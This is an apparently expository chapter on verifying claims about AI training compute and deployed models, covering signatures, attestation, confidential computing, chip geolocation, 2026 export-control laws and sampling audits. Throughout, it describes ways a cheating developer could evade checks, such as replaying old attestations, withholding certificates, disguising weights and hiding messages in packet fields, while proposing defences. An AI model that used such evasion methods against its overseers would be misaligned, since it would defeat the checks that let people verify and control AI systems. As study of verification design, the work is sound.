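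Revoking a key also casts doubt on older signatures. Suppose a thief copies the tester's private key in May and the tester revokes it a week later. The statement that the tester signed in March is still genuine, but the thief can sign a new statement and date it March. A Verifier can't tell the two apart by their signatures, because the signer writes the date. If the genuine statement was entered in an append-only public log in March, the Verifier can confirm that it was signed before the theft. Without such a record, a cautious Verifier would have to reject everything signed with the stolen key.

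### Replay and fresh challenges

A developer may be able to cheat without forging a signature, by reusing an old one in what is called a replay. Suppose that in March a chip signs a report stating that it is running the approved software. The developer saves the report, changes the software in April, and sends the saved copy to the Verifier in June. The signature is still valid, so even a perfect signature scheme does not prevent the replay. Goldwasser and colleagues explicitly exclude this from their definition of forgery, since reusing a genuine signature does not create a new one.

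The standard defence is a nonce, a random number used only once:

1. In June the Verifier picks a fresh random number of, say, 32 bytes and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip signs its report together with this number.
3. The Verifier checks the signature and checks that the number is the one it just sent.

The March report doesn't contain the June number, so it fails. The number has to be unpredictable, because if the Verifier used the date, the developer could have had the chip sign reports for every day in June before changing the software. A correct answer shows that the chip signed after the Verifier sent the number. It doesn't show what the chip does afterwards, so the Verifier has to repeat the challenge.

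Not every statement needs a nonce. "This model scored 73 on 14 March" doesn't go out of date, because it describes a past result. But a tester may withdraw its approval of a model, so "This model is approved for sale" needs an expiry date or a fresh check.

### Requiring several signatures

Some decisions are too important to leave to one key. A treaty might allow new software onto monitored chips only if three of five inspectorates approve it. Each inspectorate could simply sign separately, and the chip would count the valid signatures. Alternatively, threshold signing lets any m of n parties jointly produce a single ordinary signature, which the chip can check with one public key.

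The method works because of a fact about straight lines. Let the private key be 7, and let three parties need any two of them to sign. A dealer draws a line that passes through 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 3x, and gives the parties its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two points determine the line and so the key. From the first two, 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. (Real schemes use remainders modulo a large prime, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key.)

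The parties can sign without ever reconstructing the key. In the elliptic-curve scheme above, s = r + ck. The two parties first exchange the points r₁G and r₂G so that both can compute c. The first party then computes s₁ = r₁ + 10c, and the second computes s₂ = r₂ + 13c. Combining these gives 2s₁ − s₂ = (2r₁ − r₂) + 7c, which is a valid signature under the key 7, although nobody computed 7 to produce it. Practical schemes add protection against a party that picks its numbers dishonestly. They can also create the shares without a dealer, who would otherwise know the whole key.

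The choice of m is political. If signing requires three of five shares, a thief has to steal three, and the system survives the loss of two. Any three parties can also block a decision by refusing to sign. If one government controls three of the five inspectorates, the arrangement is no better than a single key held by that government.

### Signed model files

Some companies already sign AI models. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for doing so. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the signature as a separate file, which leaves the model unchanged. The file lists each of the model's files with its hash and includes one signature over the whole list. The publisher may use a bare key, a certificate it signed itself, a company's certificate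 chain, or a service called Sigstore that ties signatures to login identities.

One signature covers the whole list because a model also includes configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, warns that signing these parts separately could let them become inconsistent with one another. The list also lets users check only the files they need.

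NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. A customer downloads the model, the signature file and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs a free program that recomputes the hashes. The example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* is a version of Llama 3.1, which Meta made. The signature shows that NVIDIA published these files, but not that Meta made them. The instructions have the customer download both the model and the certificate from NVIDIA's servers. Someone who had taken over those servers could replace all three downloads with a matching set, so a careful customer would get the certificate separately and keep it.

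NVIDIA signs models just before publication. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release. It also suggests a second signature at publication.

Google prototyped a different way of managing keys on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes how the site signs each model automatically when a user uploads it. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for the user's login identity and records the signing in a public log. A thief who later finds the key can't do much with it, because the certificate has expired. Security then depends on the login, since anyone who takes over the account can sign as its owner.

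So far the practice mostly covers the identity of files. The Coalition for Secure AI also wants signed claims about how a developer made a model and what properties it has, such as a benchmark score. At its launch, the OpenSSF format had room for extra fields of this kind but did not yet support them.

### What the tester's signature proves

In the running example, the tester signs a statement in March such as "The model with this hash scored 73 on version 2 of this test on 14 March." The tester should compute the hash itself from the weights it tested, because a hash supplied by the developer may belong to a file the tester has never seen. In June the developer can show the signed statement to any customer, who can check it without contacting the tester. If the score is confidential, the statement can contain a salted commitment to it instead.

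A valid signature proves that someone with the tester's private key signed exactly this statement. It doesn't prove that the tester signed it, because anyone who steals the key can produce equally valid signatures. It also doesn't prove that the statement is true, because the tester may have run the test badly or taken a bribe. If the developer signs a declaration that training took 8 × 10^24 operations, the regulator knows for certain only that the developer declared it.

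Honest signers can also unknowingly vouch for something false. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders hid a backdoor in the company's network-management software during the build process, and the company then signed and shipped the software. The intruders therefore didn't need the signing key, although the Coalition for Secure AI cites the case as an example of leaked signing keys.

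Signed statements are still more useful than unsigned ones, because a signer who is caught lying can't easily deny having made the claim. The Coalition for Secure AI bases its whole approach on this: users decide whose claims to trust, and trust a signer less after a false claim. This works reasonably well for companies that need repeat customers, but it is less reassuring to a state that might discover a rival's lie only after the rival has trained a forbidden model.

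The March statement also doesn't show which model the developer is running in June. Someone has to sign a second statement: "The model now answering customers has this hash." If the developer's staff sign it, the regulator has to take the developer's word for it. The main alternative is for the chip to sign it with a key that the developer can't use for anything else.

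## The case for chips that report their own state: secure boot and attestation

If a chip signs the statement about which model is running, the regulator no longer has to take the word of the developer's staff. The best argument for this approach is that the computation happens on the chip. A power meter or network tap sits outside the chip, so the Verifier has to infer from its readings what the chip was doing, and a cheater can try to produce innocent-looking readings. Software on the chip has direct access to the code, weights and data. Baker and colleagues argue that on-chip verification entirely avoids the need to infer what the chip was doing.

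The relatively small number of chips involved also helps. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, put high-end AI chips at less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, and a handful of companies design and make them. Rules for these chips would not apply to the chips in phones and cars.

Much of the technology already ships in ordinary products. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, gives several examples. iPhones use hardware security to block unauthorised apps, Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many video games use it to combat cheating.

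In an essay for IFP, another think tank, Ammann and Dalrymple compare AI to the used-car market before the odometer. Buyers were reluctant because they couldn't tell how far a car had been driven, and honest sellers couldn't reassure them. A chip that could prove how much computing went into a model, or that the model passed a safety test, might help developers win customers as well as satisfy regulators.

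Supporters disagree about how much new hardware this needs. O'Gara and colleagues think some mechanisms may require only updates to firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. Ammann and Dalrymple want to add a separate "guarantee processor" that checks the data going in and out of the AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. They propose a three-year public programme, costing about $30 million, to build a working prototype. Both designs rely on the same basic steps, starting when the machine is switched on.

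### Secure boot

A computer starts up in stages, each of which loads the next and hands over control. Whoever controls an early stage can change everything after it. Secure boot therefore checks each stage before running it:

1. The processor runs its first code from read-only memory, which the factory fixed in the silicon. Nobody can alter this code later, even to repair a mistake in it.
2. The first code loads the second stage from ordinary storage, together with the manufacturer's public key. It hashes the key and compares the result with a hash that the factory burned into the chip. Burning means permanently breaking tiny fuses, so the owner can't replace the hash with that of another key.
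3. It uses the key to check the manufacturer's signature on the second stage. If the signature is invalid, the start-up stops.
4. If the signature is valid, the second stage runs and checks the third in the same way, and so on until the operating system is in control.

Burning in the hash instead of the whole key saves space on the chip.

These checks alone would let the owner reinstall old software. Suppose version 6 of the firmware has a flaw that lets the owner take control, and version 7 fixes it. The manufacturer's signature on version 6 is still valid, so the owner could reinstall it and use the flaw. To prevent this, the manufacturer gives each release a security number, and the chip keeps a counter that can only go up, often made of more fuses. Once version 7 has moved the counter to 7, the chip rejects anything lower. But then the manufacturer can't go back to version 6 either if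 version 7 turns out to have a worse fault.

Secure boot matters to a Verifier because system software can constrain everything a chip does afterwards. For example, a chip that will start only software that keeps an honest log will keep an honest log. Baker and colleagues set two conditions for relying on this. Tampering with secure boot must at least leave evidence, and the chip must have a private key that the Prover can neither read nor overwrite. Switching secure boot off counts as tampering, and many current products let the owner do this.

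The hardware vendor usually approves the software. Baker and colleagues suggest that a Verifier who distrusts the vendor could have this power transferred by revoking the vendor's keys. A rival state that receives the chip's reports would presumably also want a say in approving the software, perhaps through the kind of threshold signature described earlier.

### Measured boot

Secure boot tells the Verifier that the manufacturer signed whatever is running, but not which of its many signed versions it is. Measured boot fills this gap by recording each component instead of rejecting it. Before a component runs, the stage before it computes the component's hash and mixes it into a register, a small storage area on the chip:

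new = H(old || H(component))

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, "old" is the register's current value, and the double bar means joining two strings end to end. Software can change the register only by applying this formula, not by writing a chosen value into it. The register returns to its starting value only when the machine restarts.

The toy function from the section on hashing shows how this works. It adds three times the left number to seven times the right one and keeps the last two digits of the sum. Suppose the register starts at 0 and three components have the hashes 12, 47 and 85.

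- Firmware: 3 × 0 + 7 × 12 = 84, so the register becomes 84.
- Operating system: 3 × 84 + 7 × 47 = 581, so it becomes 81.
- Driver: 3 × 81 + 7 × 85 = 838, so it becomes 38.

If the developer installs an altered operating system with the hash 48, the register goes to 88 and then to 59. The altered system can't prevent this, because the firmware recorded its hash before that system ran. It could try to bring the register back to 38 by reporting a false hash for the driver. This is easy with the toy function, where a driver hash of 82 works, but with SHA-256 it would require finding a preimage.

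The machine also keeps a list of the components and their hashes. The Verifier repeats the calculation from this list and checks that the result matches the value in the register. The list needs no protection, because a false entry would give a different result.

A machine can use both methods. Secure boot blocks software that nobody approved, and measured boot lets each Verifier decide which of the approved software to accept. One regulator might accept version 7 while another requires version 8. Measured boot alone only records what the machine runs and doesn't block forbidden software, so someone has to check the record.

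### Remote attestation

Remote attestation gets this record to a distant Verifier in a form that the machine's owner can't alter. Suppose that in June the regulator wants to check one of the chips serving the developer's model:

1. The regulator sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip joins the number to its measurements, including the register values and settings such as whether debugging is switched off, and signs the result with its private key.
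3. It sends back the signed report, the list of components and its certificates.
4. The regulator follows the certificates up to a root key it already accepts, checks that nobody has revoked any of them, and then checks the signature and the random number.
5. It compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes that approved software should produce.
6. If everything matches, it accepts the report.

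NVIDIA offers attestation to owners of its data-centre GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, as part of a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. A small program on each server collects measurements, which the GPU signs. Its attestation service compares them with reference values that NVIDIA generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand. They work on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper chips, which Fleet Intelligence can monitor in other ways.

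NVIDIA therefore makes the chip, holds the root key, supplies the reference values and decides whether the measurements pass. That is adequate for a customer worried about a misconfigured driver, but a Chinese regulator would be relying on an American company at every step. The regulator could compare the measurements with the reference values itself, but a match would only show that the firmware is the one NVIDIA built. To know what the firmware does, a Verifier would need to read the source code and confirm that compiling it gives the same hash. If the code has to stay private, Baker and colleagues suggest that the two parties jointly generate the reference values by simulating a compliant start-up on hardware that keeps the code confidential.

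Even with repeated challenges, the developer could restart the machine with different software after one check and switch back before the next. Baker and colleagues list several remedies. The Verifier could send challenges at random times and demand quick answers. A hardware counter could increase whenever the chip runs without approved firmware, so a later check would reveal it. Electricity meters could confirm that the machine never restarted.

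The measurements so far cover only system software, but the regulator in the example wants to know about a model, so the chain has to continue. The approved operating system measures the program that serves the model, and that program hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the result to the record. The regulator can then look for the March hash in the June report. The regulator must also approve the serving program, because one written to deceive could load the March weights, report their correct hash, and answer customers with a second model loaded alongside.

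### Secret tests on secret weights

The March test raises a problem that attestation alone doesn't solve. The developer doesn't want to share its weights with the tester, who doesn't want to share the questions because the developer could train the model on the answers.

Confidential computing offers a way for neither to give way. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the central component as an isolated environment within a computer. The hardware encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when the computation needs them, which protects them even if someone has compromised the operating system. The person who runs the machine sees only encrypted data. A secret test could go like this:

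1. The developer and the tester agree on a program that will run the test. Both read its source code and compute its hash.
2. The machine starts the program in the isolated environment. The program generates a new key pair there, and the chip signs a report with the program's hash, the new public key and a random number from each side.
3. Both sides check the report. The developer then encrypts the weights so that only the holder of the new private key can read them, and the tester does the same with the questions.
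4. The program decrypts both, puts the questions to the model and releases only the score.
5. The chip signs the score together with the hashes of the program, the weights and the questions.

The signed report has to include the public key. Otherwise, the machine's operator could pass on a genuine report with the operator's own public key attached, and then decrypt whatever the two sides sent.

A score between 0 and 100 carries less than seven bits of information, while the weights contain trillions, which should reassure a developer who worries that the secret questions are designed to extract them. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the output in this way, to a pass or fail if necessary. The program can also run the tester's questions through the model without letting the tester read individual weights.

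A large model makes this harder. Each H100, NVIDIA's Hopper chip, holds 80 GB, so the 810 GB of weights would need at least eleven chips, and someone could intercept data passing between them. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the H100 has dedicated hardware to encrypt its connection to the server's main processor, which is enough for confidential computing on a single chip. They think that protecting several chips working together would probably require similar hardware on the fast links between them, and that future generations may include it.

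According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic, a frontier developer, and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. A pilot between willing partners is good evidence that the procedure is workable, but little evidence that it would withstand a Prover who is trying to break it. NVIDIA, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have all built or announced confidential computing for their AI chips, but Baker and colleagues expect that current versions could be hacked.

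### Workload certificates

The signed score in step 5 is an example of what Baker and colleagues call a workload certificate, a chip's signed record of which code, data and model produced a given result. Workload certificates are different from the certificates that tie a key to its owner. In the running example, the regulator would want three kinds of workload certificate.

| Computation | What the chips sign | What the regulator checks |
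|---|---|---|
| Training | Hashes of the code, the data, the starting weights and the final weights, and the number of operations | The final weights have the March hash, and the operations on all chips add up to fewer than 10^25 |
| March test | Hashes of the weights, the test program and the questions, and the score | The program and questions are the agreed ones |
| June answer | Hashes of the weights, the serving program, the customer's prompt and the answer | The weights have the March hash |

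The March hash appears in all three, so together they would show that the model answering customers is the one the tester examined and the training record describes. The developer would reveal only hashes, a score and an operation count.

A long training run would produce many certificates, one for each stretch, and each stretch should start from the final weights of the one before. The first stretch should start from random weights. If it started from weights that had already been trained, the compute count would leave out that earlier training.

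Counting the operations is also difficult. O'Gara and colleagues propose that each chip contain a meter and sign its readings. The meter might record clock cycles or some other indicator of activity. Suppose a chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second but averages 4 × 10^14 during training. The regulator could multiply the chip's running time, calculated from its clock cycles, by its top speed to get an upper limit. But for a run of 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the legal threshold, this limit would be 2 × 10^25, twice the threshold. To clear the developer, the regulator would need a meter that counts actual operations, or would have to work out the number from the certified code.

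The certificate identifies the program, so it may also help separate training from the safety tests and other work that the European Commission's rules exclude from the count.

### Certificates that never arrive

A developer could still understate the total by withholding some genuine certificates. Suppose 10,000 of these chips train a model for 30 days. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, they perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. If the developer submits certificates for only three-quarters of the work, the total comes to about 7.8 × 10^24, well under the threshold.

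Baker and colleagues describe four ways to catch this, which a Verifier could combine:

- Each chip keeps a count of the certificates it has produced in storage that the owner can't edit. The Verifier asks for a signed copy of the count and compares it with the number received.
- Each chip keeps the certificates in ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. At start-up the Verifier gives the chip an encrypted password to hold, and if the chip can return it later, the power has stayed on.
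- The Verifier adds up the chip-hours. In the example, 10,000 chips for 30 days make 7.2 million chip-hours, and the certificates account for only 5.4 million. The developer has to explain the other 1.8 million.
- Each chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives confirmation that its certificates have arrived, which would also give the Verifier a means of switching chips off.

The third method still misses undeclared chips. A developer could also mix chips that don't produce certificates into a cluster of chips that do. As a defence, each compliant chip could check that its neighbours are running the required software before exchanging data with them.

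A more basic difficulty is recognising the model. The system software can detect large blocks of numbers moving through memory, but a cheating Prover might disguise forbidden weights as the harmless output of some other program. Baker and colleagues propose that the Prover declare in advance which parts of memory hold weights and which hold data. The system software would then test the declaration against the code and the way the data move. In training, for instance, chips regularly combine their updates to the weights, which produces a characteristic pattern of traffic. The researchers say that doing this reliably is still an open research problem when the Prover is deliberately obscuring things.

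Some software exists for simpler certificates. Baker and colleagues mention a limited open-source version from 2023. According to RAND's guide, AICert, a tool of this kind from Mithril Security, was still under development and not fit for production use as of August 2025. Full workload certificates for a frontier training run are still only a design.

### Locating a chip by the speed of light

A chip with its own key can also provide evidence of where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip took 1 ms, the chip is at most about 150 km away. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, so the true distance is probably below 100 km.

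The owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but never closer, as long as the key hasn't left the chip.

This is precise enough for many export rules. Suppose a company in Singapore has bought chips that it may not send to China. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so if a chip's reply reaches a Singapore server within 13 ms of the server's request, the chip is not in mainland China. The time the chip takes to sign counts towards the total, and each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the radius within which the chip could be, but a chip in Singapore can take a few milliseconds to sign and still reply in time. CNAS recommends country-level checks of this kind and says the United States could implement them immediately. They would not reveal the chip's exact address or what it was doing.

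Finding the chip's actual position is harder. O'Gara and colleagues describe drawing a circle around each of several servers and looking for the area where the circles overlap. Internet traffic rarely takes the direct route and sometimes has to queue, so the circles are usually much too large. Some methods shrink them by assuming a typical connection speed, which gives a better estimate when no one is cheating. But the chip is then no longer guaranteed to be inside each circle, because an unusually fast connection could make it seem closer than it is. Timing could show that the training chips of the developer in the example were in the right country, but not that they were in the right building.

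### Deployments and laws in 2026

Location checks have advanced further than workload certificates because the United States wants to stop people from smuggling AI chips to China. Inspections alone are easy to evade. CNAS describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to show inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Repeated location checks would have had a good chance of exposing the move.

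According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, NVIDIA developed software in 2025 that uses the confidential-computing functions of its latest GPUs to estimate a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA introduced the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, as an option for customers. In November 2026 the company reportedly made enrolment a condition for becoming an official cloud partner in Southeast Asia (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November it announced that it would require some AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool, so that the Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where.

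The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is a small share, since NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone, by an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite. The software also sends no data directly to NVIDIA and can't identify smuggled chips by itself, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. A smuggler has no reason to install it. Missing reports become suspicious only once every buyer has to send them, and even then a chip that doesn't report may have broken down.

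China is suspicious of the same features. Its cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about whether they could serve as back doors into secure systems, which the company denies. The worry has a precedent in the Clipper chip, an encryption device promoted by the US National Security Agency in the 1990s that had a built-in way for officials to read private data.

G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, announced in February 2026 that it intended to develop an "assurance framework" for the American chips in its data centres. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*, by Combs, reports that Jacob Helberg, a US under-secretary of state, told Congress that the framework would be a voluntary pilot of "cryptographic tracking and end-user verifications". Helberg said that it could assure American policymakers that nobody was using the clusters improperly. The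 framework was only a plan when announced, and how much assurance it provides will depend on its technical design.

The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the confidential-computing company OPAQUE, uses attestation to protect a developer's model weights from customers who run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see what happens to the weights. The weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets the developer's conditions. The machine requests a single-use challenge and returns an attestation that includes the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a key for receiving the decryption key. A separate service, the key broker, releases the decryption key only after checking the certificates, signatures and revocation lists.

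OPAQUE reports running this exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but all 91 tests in its public test suite use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs entirely, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. Passing the tests confirms that the program follows the protocol's rules, but a developer would still have to test the machine where it planned to put its weights.

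The US Congress may soon make some form of location check compulsory. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* reports that the Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have required covered chips to include location verification before export, starting no later than 180 days after the bill became law. A House committee approved an amended version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could certainly do it. NVIDIA has not confirmed this, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

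By November the Senate had put the measure into its version of the annual defence bill, The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both houses still have to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

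Infobae reports that exporters could comply with the Act through site inspections or sworn statements, as well as through signals from the chips. But CSET, the Georgetown research centre, concluded in September that signals were the cheapest option, so exporters may well choose them anyway.

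## The case for recording hashes first and checking samples later

Attestation asks the Verifier to trust a chip that someone else designed and the Prover holds. Some researchers doubt that two rival states could ever agree on such a chip. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends giving the search for one a much lower priority. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip by changing only the trace impurities in its silicon, which leaves the layout the same and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

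The alternative is to assume nothing about the AI chip. Small devices outside it record hashes of the data going in and out, and the Prover keeps the data. Later the Verifier picks some records at random. The Prover reveals the data behind them inside a sealed facility that both sides have vetted, and computers there rerun the recorded work to check that it gives the recorded result.

The recording devices only have to compute hashes, so they can be much simpler than an AI chip and easier to inspect. They can also go into existing data centres. By contrast, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

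Checking only a sample is reasonable if the Prover will cheat only when it expects to get away with it. A state that wants to look compliant has to avoid detection in every check, because the Verifier needs to catch it only once.

### Shavit's weight snapshots

The approach comes from Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Each AI chip pauses at random moments, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory, and stores a hash of the copy. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew them in advance could briefly load harmless weights. The developer also keeps a transcript of the training run, which contains the settings, the data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. At first the developer gives the Verifier only hashes of the transcript's contents.

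The Verifier tests the transcript on only a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, because repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. For each pair, an isolated cluster that both sides trust starts from the first checkpoint, repeats the training on the recorded data and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

A developer might try to pass off a snapshot of a trained model as the random starting weights of a new run, or report one long run as several short ones. Shavit would therefore require developers to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a known formula, which trained weights would not fit. Developers would also have to commit to the data and settings before training, when they can't yet know what weights will result. Committing to the data in advance is hard in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts, because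 much of the data doesn't exist before training starts. Nobody has proved that these training transcripts are hard to forge, and researchers have found ways to fool an earlier method that Shavit built on.

Shavit's proposal still relied on the chip's own firmware to take the snapshots. Since an owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its protections, inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for tampering. Shavit estimated how many inspections this would take in a world with ten million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to carry out about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

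### Moving the recording off the chip

Later proposals put the recording in separate devices. Baker and colleagues describe two such layers. In one, network taps copy the data passing between chips so that the Verifier can check whether the declared work explains the traffic. In the other, trusted chips re-run samples of the declared work, and instruments such as power meters help estimate the data centre's total computing for comparison with what was declared.

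Both layers could work with AI chips that have no security features, although the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. One such design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), puts a guarantee processor, described in the last section, beside each chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists claims that flexHEG could support, including how much compute and data went into a model and how many weights it has. If such claims cover nearly all the significant work in a data centre, the developer can also show that no significant forbidden work took place there.

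*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how flexHEG devices might spread. Governments and companies could first install them to protect their own high-security data centres. An international body could later use them to check that nobody trains above an agreed threshold without approval, and would probably keep a register of all powerful AI chips. FlexHEG would reduce the problem of trusting a chip but not remove it, because both sides would have to trust the guarantee processor.

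Harack and colleagues combine narrow-purpose recording hardware in each data centre with a separate data centre, verified by both sides, that runs the confidential checks. They judge that states can't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort.

The MIRI design goes furthest in avoiding shared trust, because it has no chip that both sides must trust. Each side uses processors it trusts, and the two sides compare results. The only parts that both must trust are simple ones such as optical splitters, which copy the light in one cable into two. A basic splitter is made of strands of glass fused together, so an inspector can check it with a microscope. A splitter on the tap's output cable lets the developer see everything the tap sends to the Verifier. The developer can then recompute the hashes from its own copy of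 the traffic and confirm that the tap sent nothing else.

The developer could also try to smuggle results past the tap. Network packets contain some numbers that the sender can choose freely, and these could carry a hidden message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a gateway that overwrites these numbers with random ones and evens out packet timing. The two sides generate the random numbers together. In a typical procedure, each side commits to a number, then both open their commitments and add the numbers. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random.

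### One challenge from start to finish

Suppose the regulator wants to check that the model tested in March wrote the answers that customers received in June. In the MIRI design, a check would go like this:

1. A customer's prompt enters the data centre and the answer leaves it. A tap on the cable hashes both, in small groups of packets, along with all the other traffic.
2. The tap signs the hashes and sends them out over a split cable. The developer and the regulator both store them and note the time. The developer also keeps the traffic itself, with a list showing which hashes belong to which request and which model and software handled it.
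3. Weeks later, the regulator picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice into the sealed facility over a link that carries data in only one direction.
4. Inside the facility, the developer supplies the matching traffic and the weights. The computers there check the traffic against the tap's hashes and the weights against the March hash.
5. The computers run the model on the prompt again and compare the new answer with the recorded one.
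6. If the computers all reach the same verdict, the facility releases a pass or a fail. A fail may come with the hashes of the suspicious records. The verdict also leaves over a split cable, so the developer can see that nothing else went with it.

If the developer can't produce data that match a chosen hash, it fails the check outright. If a re-run gives a different answer, the two sides have to investigate, because the developer may have served another model or misreported its software, or there may have been a technical fault. If the facility's computers disagree with each other, the check gives no verdict, and the two sides have to investigate that too. A dishonest Verifier could cause such disagreements on purpose, since each one can leak a bit of information, so the parties would agree in advance on how many to tolerate.

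The facility needs at least three sets of computers from different suppliers, one trusted by the developer's side, one by the Verifier's side and one by a third party. Re-running a large model also takes powerful GPUs that perhaps no party fully trusts. In Cankaya's design, a small trusted computer in each set therefore sends the GPU the prompt and the weights but not the recorded answer. Without the answer to copy, a compromised GPU can match it only by doing the calculation.

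Cankaya puts the facility inside the developer's own data centre, so that confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. Harack and colleagues also consider a shared facility on neutral ground. A few shared facilities would be easier to guard than one in every data centre, but developers would have to send their confidential data off site.

Because the hashes remain valid, the Verifier can apply better tests to old records as those tests are developed. A developer that cheats therefore has to avoid detection by future tests as well as current ones, for as long as the agreement requires it to keep the data.

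For the compute claim, the records would describe training steps instead of answers. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, shows that the audit's ability to catch cheating depends on what each record includes. When the researchers left out the starting model's identity, a cheating provider could swap in a different model undetected. Without the link to the data, the provider could train on data it had never committed to, and without the link to the checkpoints, it could forge a checkpoint.

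### How many records to check

Suppose a share f of the records is false and the Verifier checks k records at random. One check misses the false records with probability 1 − f, and all k checks miss them with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the records are false and the Verifier checks 300 at random, the chance that it finds no false record is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so it has about a 95% chance of catching the developer. The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 checks work about as well on a billion records as on a million. This is why sampling could remain practical for very large data centres.

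| Records checked | Chance of a catch if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false | If one in a million records is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95.0% | 0.3% |

The last column shows the case where exactly one of a million records is false. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the Verifier would have to check 950,000 records, so sampling would save little work.

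Sampling is therefore suited to catching violations that take a lot of computing. Suppose the developer in the example disguises a quarter of its training as other work to stay under 10^25 operations. A quarter of its computing records would then be false, and 11 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that seven checks would be 99% likely to catch a developer that trained on twice as much data as it declared. But if the rule forbids using a model even once to help design a weapon, sampling would almost certainly miss one forbidden answer among millions.

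Small violations are more likely to be caught the longer they continue. A developer that falsifies 0.1% of its records has a 26% chance of being caught in one audit of 300 checks, but a 97% chance over twelve monthly audits.

The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false record. If a clever forgery passes half the time, the chance of catching at least one with 300 checks and 1% false records falls from 95% to 78%. A poor test can reduce the chance of detection as much as a small sample does.

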